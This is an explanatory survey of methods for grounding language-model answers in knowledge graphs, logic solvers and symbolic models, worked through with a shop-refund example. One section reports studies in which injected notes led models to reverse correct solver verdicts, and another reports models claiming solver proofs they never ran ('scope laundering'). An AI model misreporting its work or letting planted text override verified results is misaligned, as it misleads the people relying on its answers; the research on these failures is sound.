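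The paper's example is the scientific literature on making metal-organic polyhedra, cage-shaped molecules built from metal units and organic connectors. Agents extract the recipes from articles, check them against the rules and repair them. The paper presents this as a proof of principle on one body of literature, and it demonstrates that the records stay consistent with the rules. The records can still be wrong, because an agent that misreads 80 degrees as 180 creates a heating step that the rules allow. Agents also translate the ontology into tools, so a mistranslated rule would apply to every later record. It would be sensible for a person to review the tools before use, which takes far less time than reviewing all the records.

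### Real paths that miss the question

In one of Luo and colleagues' failure cases, the model was asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. It wrote a path from Bligh to a government position she held, and from there to the position's jurisdiction, Queensland. Every link is in the graph, but the answer is wrong because the path leads to where she held office rather than to her electorate, South Brisbane.

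Improving the mask would not prevent this, because the graph records which links exist, but whether a link is relevant depends on the question, which is in English. The shop's confusion of purchase and delivery dates could arise in the same way, because the graph correctly links an order to both dates.

For refunds, an ordinary program can follow the link to the purchase date without the model. Masking paths makes most sense when the questions vary too much for anyone to list the right links beforehand. The model then has to interpret each question, and the mask at least prevents it from inventing paths.

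### Missing facts

Luo and colleagues also asked their system who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph did not contain the actor, William Roache, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". Like the shop's true-or-false schema, the tree of paths had no option for questions the graph could not answer, so the model had to write a real path even though none led to the answer.

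A path missing from a knowledge graph can mean that a claim is false or that nobody entered the fact. Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that no rule using only the graph can always tell which. Their example is the question of when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won baseball's World Series. Suppose the graph links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but has nothing about championships, and the model proposes 2014. The graph would be the same whether or not the Giants last won in 2014, so a rule that uses only the graph must make the same decision in both cases, however well it searches. Whether it accepts or rejects 2014, it is wrong in one of them.

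Missing facts are a bigger problem on longer paths. If each necessary fact has an independent 90% chance of being in the retrieved graph, a two-hop path is complete 81% of the time and a four-hop path 66% of the time. A rule that requires a complete path cannot keep the right answer more often than that, unless another path also supports the answer. Real gaps cluster, because when an entity is missing, all its facts are missing.

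Li and Song distinguish four ways of using a graph, which differ in how they treat a missing path:

| Regime | Effect of a missing path | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance retrieval | None, because the graph only adds text to the prompt | Exploring a subject |
| Soft grounding | The answer becomes less probable | The graph is useful but has gaps |
| Hard grounding | The system excludes the answer | The graph is complete for the entities, relations and period in question |
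| Selective grounding | The system declines, or marks the answer as unverified | Users need to know which claims the graph supports |

Soft grounding multiplies the model's probability for each candidate answer by e^(−λE) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. E is a penalty that grows as the graph's support for the answer weakens, and λ sets how much weight the graph gets. Suppose the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.6 and a rival answer 0.4, and the graph fully supports the rival but has no path for 2014. With λ = 1 and penalties of 2 for 2014 and 0 for the rival, the weights are 0.08 and 0.4, and the probabilities become 0.17 and 0.83. Hard grounding is the same calculation with an infinite penalty, which would reduce 2014 to zero. A finite penalty keeps 2014 as a candidate, so the system can search again before ruling it out. Li and Song also hold that an answer the graph contradicts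 should get a larger penalty than one it merely fails to support. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments, so the right size for the penalties in practice is an open question.

A token mask built from a graph is hard grounding, and most of the public graphs in these experiments are far from complete. A shop's own order records suit this method much better, because an order missing from them very probably does not exist. ReFactX adds selective grounding through its "I don't know" rule, which helps explain its high precision and low accuracy on familiar subjects. But that rule is only an instruction in the prompt, and the same prompt permits the model to assume that an event did not happen if it finds no proof. An incomplete graph cannot support that inference.

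### Checks with three outcomes

Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, applies the distinction after generation. A model proposes candidate answers, and a program checks each against simple rules taken from the question. A rule can come out as satisfied, violated or unknown, and the program rejects a candidate only for a violation. For the question of which drugs treat a disease without causing a certain side effect, the outcomes are:

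| Rule | If the graph contains the link | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The drug treats the disease | Satisfied | Unknown |
| The drug does not cause the side effect | Violated | Unknown |

Another rule requires the candidate to be a drug, and for this rule the program treats any mismatch as a violation. Each remaining candidate gets a score for the share of positive rules it satisfies.

Kitzelmann tested this on Hetionet, a graph of biomedical facts, with simulated candidate lists that mixed correct and wrong answers. On questions that excluded a side effect, the checks raised the share of correct candidates from 17% to 62%. On plain questions about treatment, the share rose only from 66% to 70%, because the checks treat a missing treatment link as unknown and don't reject the candidate. The checks never rejected a correct answer, but the design of the test guaranteed this. How well they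 would work on a real model's candidates depends on the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

When Kitzelmann deleted 10% of the relevant links, the share of correct candidates on the side-effect questions after checking fell from 62% to 53%. Drugs whose side-effect link had been deleted now passed as unknown. A doctor should therefore not read "unknown" as "safe", and keeping such a drug on the list is reasonable only if someone looks into it before prescribing.

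All these methods handle wrong facts worse than missing ones. Kitzelmann assumes that everything in the graph is true, so a false link would either make the program reject a good drug or count as support for a bad one. A mask allows a path through a false link like any other, and that path would count toward the 100% score for real paths. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the graph with other sources, such as documents and web data, because nothing in the graph marks the error.

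## Translating a problem into logic and letting a solver answer it

A token mask built from a knowledge graph guarantees that each fact the model writes is in the graph, but the model still draws the conclusion. A solver pipeline gives that step to a program. It has three stages:

1. The language model translates the problem into a formal language, a step known as autoformalization.
2. A solver computes what follows.
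3. The language model reports the result in ordinary language.

Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, started this line of work. According to *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026), LINC translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic and passes them to a theorem prover, and Logic-LM translates the problem, runs a solver and then interprets the result.

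### A small problem

First-order logic describes things by their properties and relations. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Suppose the shop has two rules about late refunds and two facts about customers:

| English | Formula |
|---|---|
| Only members can get a late refund. | ∀x (LateRefund(x) → Member(x)) |
| Every member has a card. | ∀x (Member(x) → HasCard(x)) |
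| Omar has no card. | ¬HasCard(omar) |
| Dana is a member. | Member(dana) |

To check whether Omar can get a late refund, the solver adds the claim LateRefund(omar) to the premises and tests whether all five formulas can be true together. They can't, because Omar would then be a member and would have a card, but he has none. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the claim is false and the model reports that Omar can't get the refund.

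For Dana, the solver finds that the premises are consistent with a late refund. It then checks the premises with the opposite claim instead, ¬LateRefund(dana), and they are consistent with that too. Under the rule, only members can get late refunds, but not every member is entitled to one. The right answer is therefore "uncertain", and someone at the shop has to decide.

Now suppose the model mistranslates the first rule as ∀x (Member(x) → LateRefund(x)), which means that every member can get a late refund. Dana is a member, so the solver proves in one step that Dana can get one. The formula is well-formed and the proof is valid, so any proof checker would accept it. The answer is still wrong, because the proof relies on a rule the shop never made.

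### Formulas that parse

A solver rejects any formula with a syntax error, and small models make many such errors. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) used a grammar for first-order logic to constrain the translation, then passed the result to the theorem prover Prover9. They tested 13 open models on the 204 test problems of FOLIO, whose answers are true, false or uncertain. The table gives percentages for three of the models. A formula "runs" if the prover accepts it.

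| Model | Examples in prompt | Runs, no mask | Runs, mask | Correct, no mask | Correct, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 7 | 60 | 2 | 21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 41 | 90 | 23 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5 | 65 | 62 | 36 | 26 |

The mask raised Gemma 2 2B's score tenfold, but only 35% of the translations that ran led to the right answer, about the same as guessing among three answers. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 57% did, so the mask helped most where the model could already translate and its errors were mainly in notation.

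On arithmetic word problems from GSM-Symbolic, the mask lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score from 56% to 36%, although 99% of the formulas it wrote with the mask ran. Raspanti and colleagues suspect that the mask distorts the probabilities of a model that already translates well enough without it.

Even with the mask, many formulas failed to run, because a context-free grammar can't enforce consistent use of names, in logic or in code. A model may write a predicate (the name of a property or relation) with one argument in one formula and two in another. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` followed by `Sees(Mouse)`. Another model used "platypus" both as the name of an individual and as a property.

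Their remedy is to have the model list its predicates first, so that a checker can correct the list before the model writes the formulas in a separate step. The split helped in some cases even without the checker. A fine-tuned Qwen3 4B's score rose from 51.6% to 64.4% on ProntoQA, a set of computer-generated deduction problems, but fell from 40.4% to 38.4% on FOLIO, which people wrote.

Another approach leaves the notation to an ordinary program. *NL2LOGIC* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) has the model break a sentence down step by step instead of writing a whole formula. The model decides whether the sentence states a single fact, makes a claim about all or some things, or joins smaller sentences with a word like "or". It then splits off the outermost part and repeats the process on what remains. The result is a tree. A program collects every name and its number of arguments, then converts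 the tree into the solver's language. About 99% of the translations were syntactically correct. Putra and colleagues also report that semantic correctness, averaged over 12 models, was 30% higher than with Raspanti and colleagues' mask.

The tree doesn't guarantee the meaning, as the paper's own worked example demonstrates. The sentence is that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug, or not a student and aware of it. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the paper gives this formula:

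(Student(Rina) ∧ Aware(Rina)) ∨ (¬Student(Rina) ∧ ¬Aware(Rina))

This makes Rina either an aware student or an unaware non-student, which is the negation of the sentence. The formula would pass every syntax check, and a solver would draw inferences from it without reporting an error.

### Formulas that mean the right thing

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how much these two kinds of correctness can differ. Their system translates engineering requirements into linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The requirement that a sensor eventually calibrate after it detects an obstacle becomes G(q → F s), meaning "always, if q, then eventually s".

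A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters writes the requirement in a restricted English that uses those words, while a token mask constrains its output. A program converts this text into logic, and another program, Spot, rejects any formula that no system could satisfy or that every system satisfies. A repair step tries to fix whatever fails.

On held-out requirements, 93.7% of the outputs were syntactically correct, but only 27.8% were logically equivalent to the reference formula. Only about a third of the formulas that passed all the automatic checks were right. Without the mask, syntactic correctness fell to 86.8%, while equivalence fell less, to 25.3%.

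Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the wrong formulas that passed the checks. In 41% of them, the model grouped the parts wrongly. For example, (p U q) → r means "if p lasts until q, then r", while p U (q → r) means "p lasts until a moment when, if q holds, r does too". In another 28%, the model confused "until" with a similar operator.

The 27.8% probably understates the system's quality, because a requirement can have more than one reasonable translation and the test accepted only formulas equivalent to the reference. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of two collections of translated sentences in which up to 48% had several legitimate readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the gap, since general models did worse on the same requirements. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples, got 15.4% right.

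### Choosing the formal language

NeuroNL2LTL did much better when the model wrote restricted English than when it wrote temporal logic directly, with equivalence of 27.8% versus 16.7%. The direct version also lacked the mask, which the researchers could apply only to the restricted English, but the mask alone accounts for just 2.5 points of the difference.

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four languages on seven models. Two are logic-programming languages, Pyke and Answer Set Programming (ASP), in which a program is a set of if-then rules. The other two are notations for the same first-order logic. One uses the usual mathematical symbols, and the other is the format of NLTK, a Python library. These are the average percentages of problems solved on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, another set of computer-generated problems:

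| Language | Solved |
|---|---|
| First-order logic, mathematical symbols | 65.3 |
| First-order logic, NLTK format | 60.4 |
| ASP | 53.9 |
| Pyke | 45.8 |

The ranking changed from model to model. Llama 8B solved 52% of the problems when it used mathematical symbols and 7% when it used ASP, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did best with ASP. Many of the differences within one model were small enough to be due to chance. The language also has to be able to express the problem, and Beiser and colleagues left ASP and Pyke out of their FOLIO tests because FOLIO needs forms of reasoning that standard logic programming can hardly express. An engineer should probably start with ordinary first-order logic and test the alternatives on the model in question.

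### Sending errors back

Logic-LM returns the solver's error message to the model and asks for a corrected formula. This can repair a missing bracket or an undeclared name, but not the reversed rule about members, because it doesn't cause a solver error.

Repair can also make a system look more reliable than it is. NeuroNL2LTL's repair step repaired 87.3% of the outputs that failed a check, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. A failed check is often a sign that the model misunderstood a hard requirement, and fixing the notation hides the misunderstanding without correcting it. A system should therefore record which formulas it repaired and send those to a person first.

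### Checking the meaning

An easy way to check a formula's meaning is to translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how many words the two texts share, giving more weight to rarer words. The system translated 2,100 specifications into propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for every", and the solver's verdict was right for 94.5% of them. Accepting only translations with a similarity of at least 75% rejected about a third of them without improving accuracy, since about 94% of the accepted ones were right. Shared words are weak evidence of shared meaning, since "only members" and "all members" differ by one word. Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues note that the procedure doesn't test equivalence.

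FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's system, instead compares the formula with translations that don't come from a language model:

1. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand, produces the possible analyses of the sentence.
2. A program works out the possible scopes of words like "every" and "a", and turns each reading into a formula.
3. The SMT solver Z3 looks for a situation in which the model's formula and a reading differ. If none exists, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the formula.
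4. If the search covered all the readings and none matched, FOL-Proof rejects the formula. If the search was incomplete, it abstains.

"Every student read a book", for instance, can mean that each student read some book, possibly a different one, or that they all read the same book. FOL-Proof accepts both readings, whereas a test against a single reference would mark one of them wrong.

Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas and planted one mistake in half of them. FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. Qwen2.5 7B, the best language model they used as a judge, accepted 98.8% of the right formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A larger judge would presumably do better. On shorter sentences, the planted mistakes included reversed implications like the one in Dana's case, and FOL-Proof caught them all.

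They then placed FOL-Proof between three small translators and a program that derives conclusions. The program could answer a question only if every premise and the question itself had a certificate. The table compares this with using the first translation that compiled. "Solved" is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and "accuracy" is the percentage correct among those answered.

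| Problems | Solved, no check | Accuracy, no check | Solved, FOL-Proof | Accuracy, FOL-Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5 | 85.2 | 25.5 | 100 |
| RuleTaker | 85.3 | 88.4 | 70.2 | 100 |
| ProntoQA | 51.1 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 100 |

On ProofWriter, reaching perfect accuracy meant losing two thirds of the correct answers, because a single uncertified premise blocks the whole problem. That is a good tradeoff for a payment program that can pass the blocked cases to a person, but a poor one for a study aid.

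These benchmarks use simple, regular English, and Clark and Katz prepared a set of interpretation rules for each, partly by testing them on benchmark cases. Contracts and customers' emails would be much harder. A long sentence can have thousands of analyses, and FOL-Proof abstains when it can't search them all.

A certificate shows only that the grammar allows a reading, not that the writer meant it. FOL-Proof certified some translations that turned sentences like "Some A is not P" into "No A is P", a reading the grammar permits but people rarely intend.

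FOL-Proof can also guide repairs. A model had three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected translations. When told only that the translation had been rejected, it produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases. Adding a short diagnosis of the error, such as a wrong quantifier or a reversed implication, raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the closest acceptable readings raised it to 62.6%. In the last case, the grammar has already generated the formulas, so the model mainly has to pick one and copy it.

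### When the model misreports the solver

Suppose the translation is right and the solver has returned the correct result. The model still has to tell the user, and Huang and Deng found that previous work had hardly studied this step, which they call narration. They describe the whole pipeline as a chain:

question → formula → verdict and certificate → checked verdict → answer

A language model translates the problem into a logical formula and, at the end, writes the answer. In between, the solver returns a verdict on the formula, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", with a certificate that a small separate program can check. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate can be an assignment of true and false values that makes the formula true. The certificate proves the solver's verdict about the formula, but it doesn't verify the sentence the model writes from it.

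A fixed rule, which Huang and Deng write as ρ, converts the solver's verdict into an answer. The rule depends on what the solver tested. For Omar, "unsatisfiable" means no because the solver tested the claim itself. If it had tested the opposite claim, "unsatisfiable" would mean yes.

The experiments tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on small logic problems whose verdicts the researchers had checked independently. Each model received the formula and the correct verdict, and had to state the conclusion. With no interference, the models got 4 of 240 conclusions wrong. The researchers then added text that contradicted the verdict, either inside the formula or in a note beside it, to imitate a case where part of the material comes from someone who wants a different answer.

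The models reversed the correct conclusion in 61% of these trials, with rates ranging from 28% for Qwen2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. In a separate test that only put pressure on the model, gpt-oss-20B had never contradicted a verdict. One of the four kinds of added text contained no instruction but worked as well as any, with a rate of 71%. A system prompt warning the model not to trust the formula or the notes cut the average to 14%. When the researchers wrote text to get around the warning, the rate was 43% for one version and 22% for another.

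In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that only checks whether the model quoted the verdict correctly would miss all of these cases. Comparing the model's conclusion with ρ applied to the verdict would catch every reversal, and Huang and Deng prove that no monitor can catch them all without seeing both the conclusion and the verdict. But this comparison requires computing the correct conclusion, so the program might as well print that conclusion itself.

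They propose enforcing this in code, which applies ρ to the checked verdict and puts the result in the answer, whatever the model wrote. The rate of reversed conclusions is then zero by construction, provided the translation is right and the verdict determines the answer. The model's surrounding explanation can still contradict the inserted result.

The tests covered only yes-or-no conclusions and did not include frontier models, which may resist such text better. The shop still has good reason to use the enforcement, because the model that writes its replies reads messages from customers who want refunds.

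### Solvers against models that reason for themselves

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared the pipeline with direct reasoning on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Given a clause and a statement, the system had to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They relabelled existing data by strict logic, under which a statement follows only if the clause and the statement's negation can't both be true.

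Each model answered in three ways: directly, by translating the text into formulas and working out the result itself, and by translating the text into formulas and having Z3 work out the result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
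| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Working from their own formulas, the models beat Z3 in all five cases. They beat direct answering in only three, and by a wide margin only with Claude. Three of the five solver pipelines did no better than the 48% that answering "neutral" every time would score. Broken code explains part of the solver pipelines' poor results. After three rounds of correction, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, but none of Claude's were.

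Missing assumptions are harder to fix. One clause requires the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This rules out purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, which the clause doesn't settle. Models tend to make such assumptions without mentioning them, while a solver uses only what the formulas contain. Translators also add assumptions that the text doesn't support, and the solver then treats them as true. Even the two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

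A model reasoning over formulas may gain accuracy but lose faithfulness. The prompt asked for the result of running the solver, but the model did not run it. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with real Z3 runs and found that models often reported "follows" or "contradicts" where Z3 returned neutral. They call this scope laundering, and its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable programs. Many of these answers may have been right, but a lawyer who reads that a solver proved a conclusion will check it less carefully than one who knows that a model judged it plausible. A system should therefore label an answer as proved only when its code has run the solver.

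The researchers suggest a better use for a neutral result, though they haven't tested it. A solver can find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and a lawyer can then accept or reject them. In Dana's case, the shop's manager would have to decide whether every member can get a late refund.

Stronger reasoning has also reduced the solver's advantage on logic puzzles. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared Logic-LM with step-by-step reasoning on five benchmarks, using the same models for both. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored higher on four of the five, including 96.0% to 75.3% on puzzles about putting objects in order. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, step-by-step reasoning generally scored higher, including 99.6% to 84.2% on ProntoQA. Beiser and colleagues' results for R1 are less one-sided. In the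 best runs, both step-by-step reasoning and translation into first-order logic reached at least 99%, though the translations averaged only 85.5% across the eight prompt styles and two datasets.

The likely reason is that the pipeline uses the model only to translate, and a better reasoner isn't necessarily a much better translator. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with R1 raised Logic-LM's average by 6.2 points. The paper's own method gained 12.0 points by translating only the sentences it could translate confidently, leaving the rest in English, and having the model do the reasoning. This method gives up the solver's guarantee because solvers can't process English sentences.

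R1 is now an old model, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve most of these puzzles without help. A solver is still useful when someone needs a proof that others can check, when a problem has too many combinations to work through in text, or when the same rules apply to thousands of cases. The shop's policy rarely changes, so an engineer can translate it once, and the manager can test the formulas on cases like Omar's and Dana's. Testing Dana's case would expose the reversed rule before it affected any customer. After that, the model only has to supply the facts of each new case.

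## A symbolic model that fixes the content while the language model writes

After the program refuses the kettle refund, the shop still needs a letter that is warmer than a template but consistent with the decision. Several systems aim for this by having a formal model determine the content while the language model chooses the wording. They differ mainly in how much of the text the language model writes and whether anything checks what it wrote.

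### Ivy's models of a skill

Ivy, an AI coach from Georgia Tech, answers students' questions about skills taught in an online graduate course on AI. For each skill, an expert writes a Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model. The task part states a goal and the conditions that must hold before and after the task. The method part gives the procedure as a finite-state machine, and the knowledge part defines the objects involved.

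Dass and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which three guards and three prisoners have to cross a river. Prisoners must never outnumber the guards on a bank that has any guards. Someone has to bring the boat back, so a student may ask how to return a guard safely. The method for this step is a small state machine:

| State | What happens | If the arrangement is safe | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
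| 0 | The guard boards the boat | Go to state 1 | Fail |
| 1 | The boat crosses | Go to state 2 | Fail |
| 2 | The guard gets off | Go to state 3 | Fail |
| 3 | The goal, a safe arrangement | Stop | – |

Ivy's earlier TMK models were less formal. They would describe this step in a sentence, for example as moving a guard back while keeping everyone safe, without specifying states or conditions.

Each question passes through four stages:

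1. **Scope check.** The language model receives the question and the names of the entries in the TMK model, and decides whether they are related. If they aren't, the question goes to an ordinary retrieval system that searches the course transcripts.
2. **Retrieval.** The model estimates how detailed the answer should be, on a scale from 1 to 4, and a similarity search returns that many TMK entries.
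3. **Constrained synthesis.** The model writes an answer from the first entry, then revises it once for each further entry.
4. **Clean-up.** The model shortens the answer and keeps only what bears on the question.

### How Ivy scored

Dass and colleagues asked four systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, the same 20 questions, five on each of four skills. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

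| System | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy with formal TMK models | 65 | 15 | 20 |
| Ivy with simple TMK models | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Retrieval from course transcripts | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 15 | 40 | 45 |

Each system gave 20 answers, so each answer is worth five points. Ivy's lead of ten answers over plain GPT-4o-mini is probably real, but its lead of six over ordinary retrieval could be chance. The formal models produced four wrong answers and the simple ones two. That difference means little, but the formal state machines clearly didn't make answers more correct.

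One expert judged correctness for each skill and had also written that skill's TMK model. An answer that closely follows the model will naturally look right to the model's author. Ivy also had better material, since it retrieved an expert's summary of the procedure while the ordinary retrieval system searched lecture transcripts. The tie between Ivy's two versions suggests that this material accounts for most of the gain.

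Formal models did score higher on structure. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experts rated how clearly each answer explained the conditions for a step, its purpose, and the way the task breaks down into parts. The formal version scored 1.60, 1.33 and 1.50 respectively, and the simple version scored 1.50, 1.17 and 1.30. Ordinary retrieval came close on conditions, with 1.40, but scored only 0.70 on the breakdown.

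Dass and colleagues label these as averages over fully correct answers only, but plain GPT-4o-mini had three correct answers, and three whole-number ratings can't average 0.70. All the figures fit averages over 10 or 12 answers per system, so they probably include some wrong answers. The other raters, who judged only the structure, were developers on the Ivy team. Nobody tested whether students learned more.

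### Whether the logic can drift

Ivy gives the language model the structure only as static context, and its published algorithm has no token mask and no check of the finished answer against the state machine. Dass and colleagues nevertheless write that in Ivy's explanations the wording is flexible but "the logic cannot drift".

Some of the paper's own examples drift from the symbolic model. Ivy's answer about returning a guard includes the advice to "revise passengers" if the first state is unsafe. The advice is sensible, but the state machine has no such step and fails instead. Another question is about the requirements of the "mapping" operation in analogical reasoning. The retrieved method declares two inputs, a target problem and a source case, but Ivy's final answer lists three because the model treated an internal variable as an input. The mistake appeared in the third stage, and the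 clean-up did not remove it. A short program could have caught it by comparing the two lists of inputs.

Making the structure in a prompt more explicit doesn't reliably fix this. In *FASTRIC*, Jin (2025) wrote a three-state machine for a kindergarten mathematics tutor into a prompt at four levels of detail and scored how closely each model followed it, from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.00 at the three most detailed levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the third level but 0.39 at the fourth, the most detailed. If ordinary code tracked the state, the level of detail in the prompt could not affect which state came next.

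A symbolic model can also supply only the content it contains. A TMK model describes the correct procedure but not the mistakes students make. In *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, Jin, Dass and Goel (2026) tested a later version of Ivy, which runs on GPT-5 nano, on 38 answer options from nine quiz questions. With TMK models alone, its feedback scored 1.42 out of 2 for accuracy but only 0.47 for giving the student a clear next step. They then added instructors' notes on the likely false belief behind each wrong option. The next-step score rose to 1.32. Accuracy rose to 1.58, but that increase could be due to chance.

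Writing these models by hand takes a lot of expert time. *Developing Models of Procedural Skills using an AI-assisted Text-to-Model Approach* (2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts TMK models from course materials under expert guidance. The method provided Ivy with models for the whole course for the first time, and 115 students used them in spring 2026.

### Explanations from a solver's conflict

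In Ivy, a similarity search picks the content. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, have a solver work it out for each question. One of their applications plans a degree by choosing subjects for six semesters that best fit the job a student wants. The student can then ask why the plan isn't different, for example why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4. The system answers in five steps:

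1. It turns the question into a constraint, here that Programming Fundamentals must be in semester 4.
2. It adds the requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the original.
3. The solver looks for such a plan. If none exists, it returns a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but could if any one of them were dropped.
4. Templates turn each constraint into an English sentence, and a program links the constraints that share a variable. The result is the graph of reasons.
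5. GPT-4o receives the reasons and links and writes the explanation.

In this case the conflict comes from a chain of requirements. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory, runs only in autumn, and requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both of those run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. If the student takes Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester, the next chance to take either is semester 6, which leaves no autumn semester for Operating Systems Programming.

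The solver also protects against questions with a false premise. When the researchers asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3, a language model without the solver's result made up a conflict with later subjects. The solver found no conflict, because semester 3 would work equally well, and the system can tell the student this.

GPT-4o writes the whole explanation, and nothing checks it. In its published answer about semester 4, GPT-4o wrote that Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming "need to be completed" before Operating Systems Programming. The rule requires only one of them, and the student's plan doesn't include Object Oriented Programming. A student who believed the explanation would conclude that the plan was invalid. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the explanation correct and count all eight reasons as present.

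Their main measure, completeness, is the share of the solver's reasons that the explanation mentions. On 65 questions about degree plans, completeness was 84% when GPT-4o received the links between reasons and 64% when it received only the list. On scheduling problems, the figures were 85% and 69%. The links made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. Completeness doesn't measure false statements, and as the example shows, a reason can count as mentioned even when the model has changed its meaning.

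### Chatbots and references

*Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) uses a logic program to choose a chatbot's next move. In its restaurant guide, GPT-4 turns a request for anything except curry into a formal condition that rules out Indian and Thai food. The logic program then decides whether to ask another question or recommend a restaurant, and a language model phrases the reply. In the published conversation, the reply describes a restaurant with an average rating as serving "delicious food", although none of the conditions shown refers to taste. That addition is harmless, but the model could add a promise to a refund letter in the same way.

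One remedy is to stop the model from writing the values that matter. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen et al., 2023), the model writes a basketball report but puts a reference to a data field wherever a team's name or score belongs, and a program fills in the values. The model can't misquote a score, but it can refer to the wrong field. More than 99% of the references in 20 reports were right. In a separate test, people checked the finished texts 20% faster when they could see where each value came from. The program doesn't check the words between the references, so the model could still describe a narrow win as an easy one.

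### ABDA-NL

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model fewer words to write. It is a system for exploring disputes such as *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case in which two men claimed the same baseball. An expert writes the case as facts, assumptions and rules that allow exceptions. One rule is that if Popov testified to having full control of the ball, then normally he had it. This rule is defeated by another, that inconsistent testimony is not enough on its own.

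An engine builds every possible argument from these rules, 77 in this case, and finds which ones attack each other. It accepts an argument if nothing successfully attacks it, or if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. It then labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. The explanation is built from templates and sets out each claim, the challenges to it and the replies, using descriptions from a glossary. The language model writes none of this text, so the explanation works with the model switched off. The sentences are stiff ("IF … THEN NORMALLY …"), and a wrong glossary entry would make every sentence that uses it wrong.

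The model does two other jobs. The first is answering questions in a chat, using the case documents and the engine's current labels. Before the user sees an answer, the server checks each citation and checks that each quotation appears word for word in the passages it supplied. If a draft fails, the server sends it back to the model once. If the second draft also fails, the user gets a short notice instead.

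The model's own sentences around the quotations are not checked this way. The prompt instructs the model to repeat the engine's labels, and Bowers and colleagues admit a model to the service only if it reports every label correctly in a set of tests. The model could still call an accepted claim rejected in a later answer, just as models misreport solver results. The correct label appears in a panel beside the chat, so an attentive user could notice the error.

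In the second job, the model turns a plain-English request into a proposed rule. A token mask or similar schema constraint enforces the form of the proposal, and a program rejects any that refer to unknown rules or are otherwise impossible. The user then sees the rule in formal notation and as a template sentence, and nothing changes until the user accepts it. In the shop example, a manager who typed that only members can get late refunds would see the reversed rule as a sentence starting with "IF the customer is a member", and would have a fair chance of spotting the mistake. Bowers and colleagues report no error rates and no user study, so it's unclear how often people spot such mistakes.

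### Generators that agents write in advance

A language model can also do all its work before the system is used. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had agents write Python programs that turn facts from a knowledge graph into sentences. One agent writes test inputs, a second designs the program, and a third writes the code. A fourth runs the program and has a language model judge whether each text matches its facts, and a fifth works out what to fix. The loop ends when every test passes or the agents reach a limit. The finished programs average 168 lines and use no language model.

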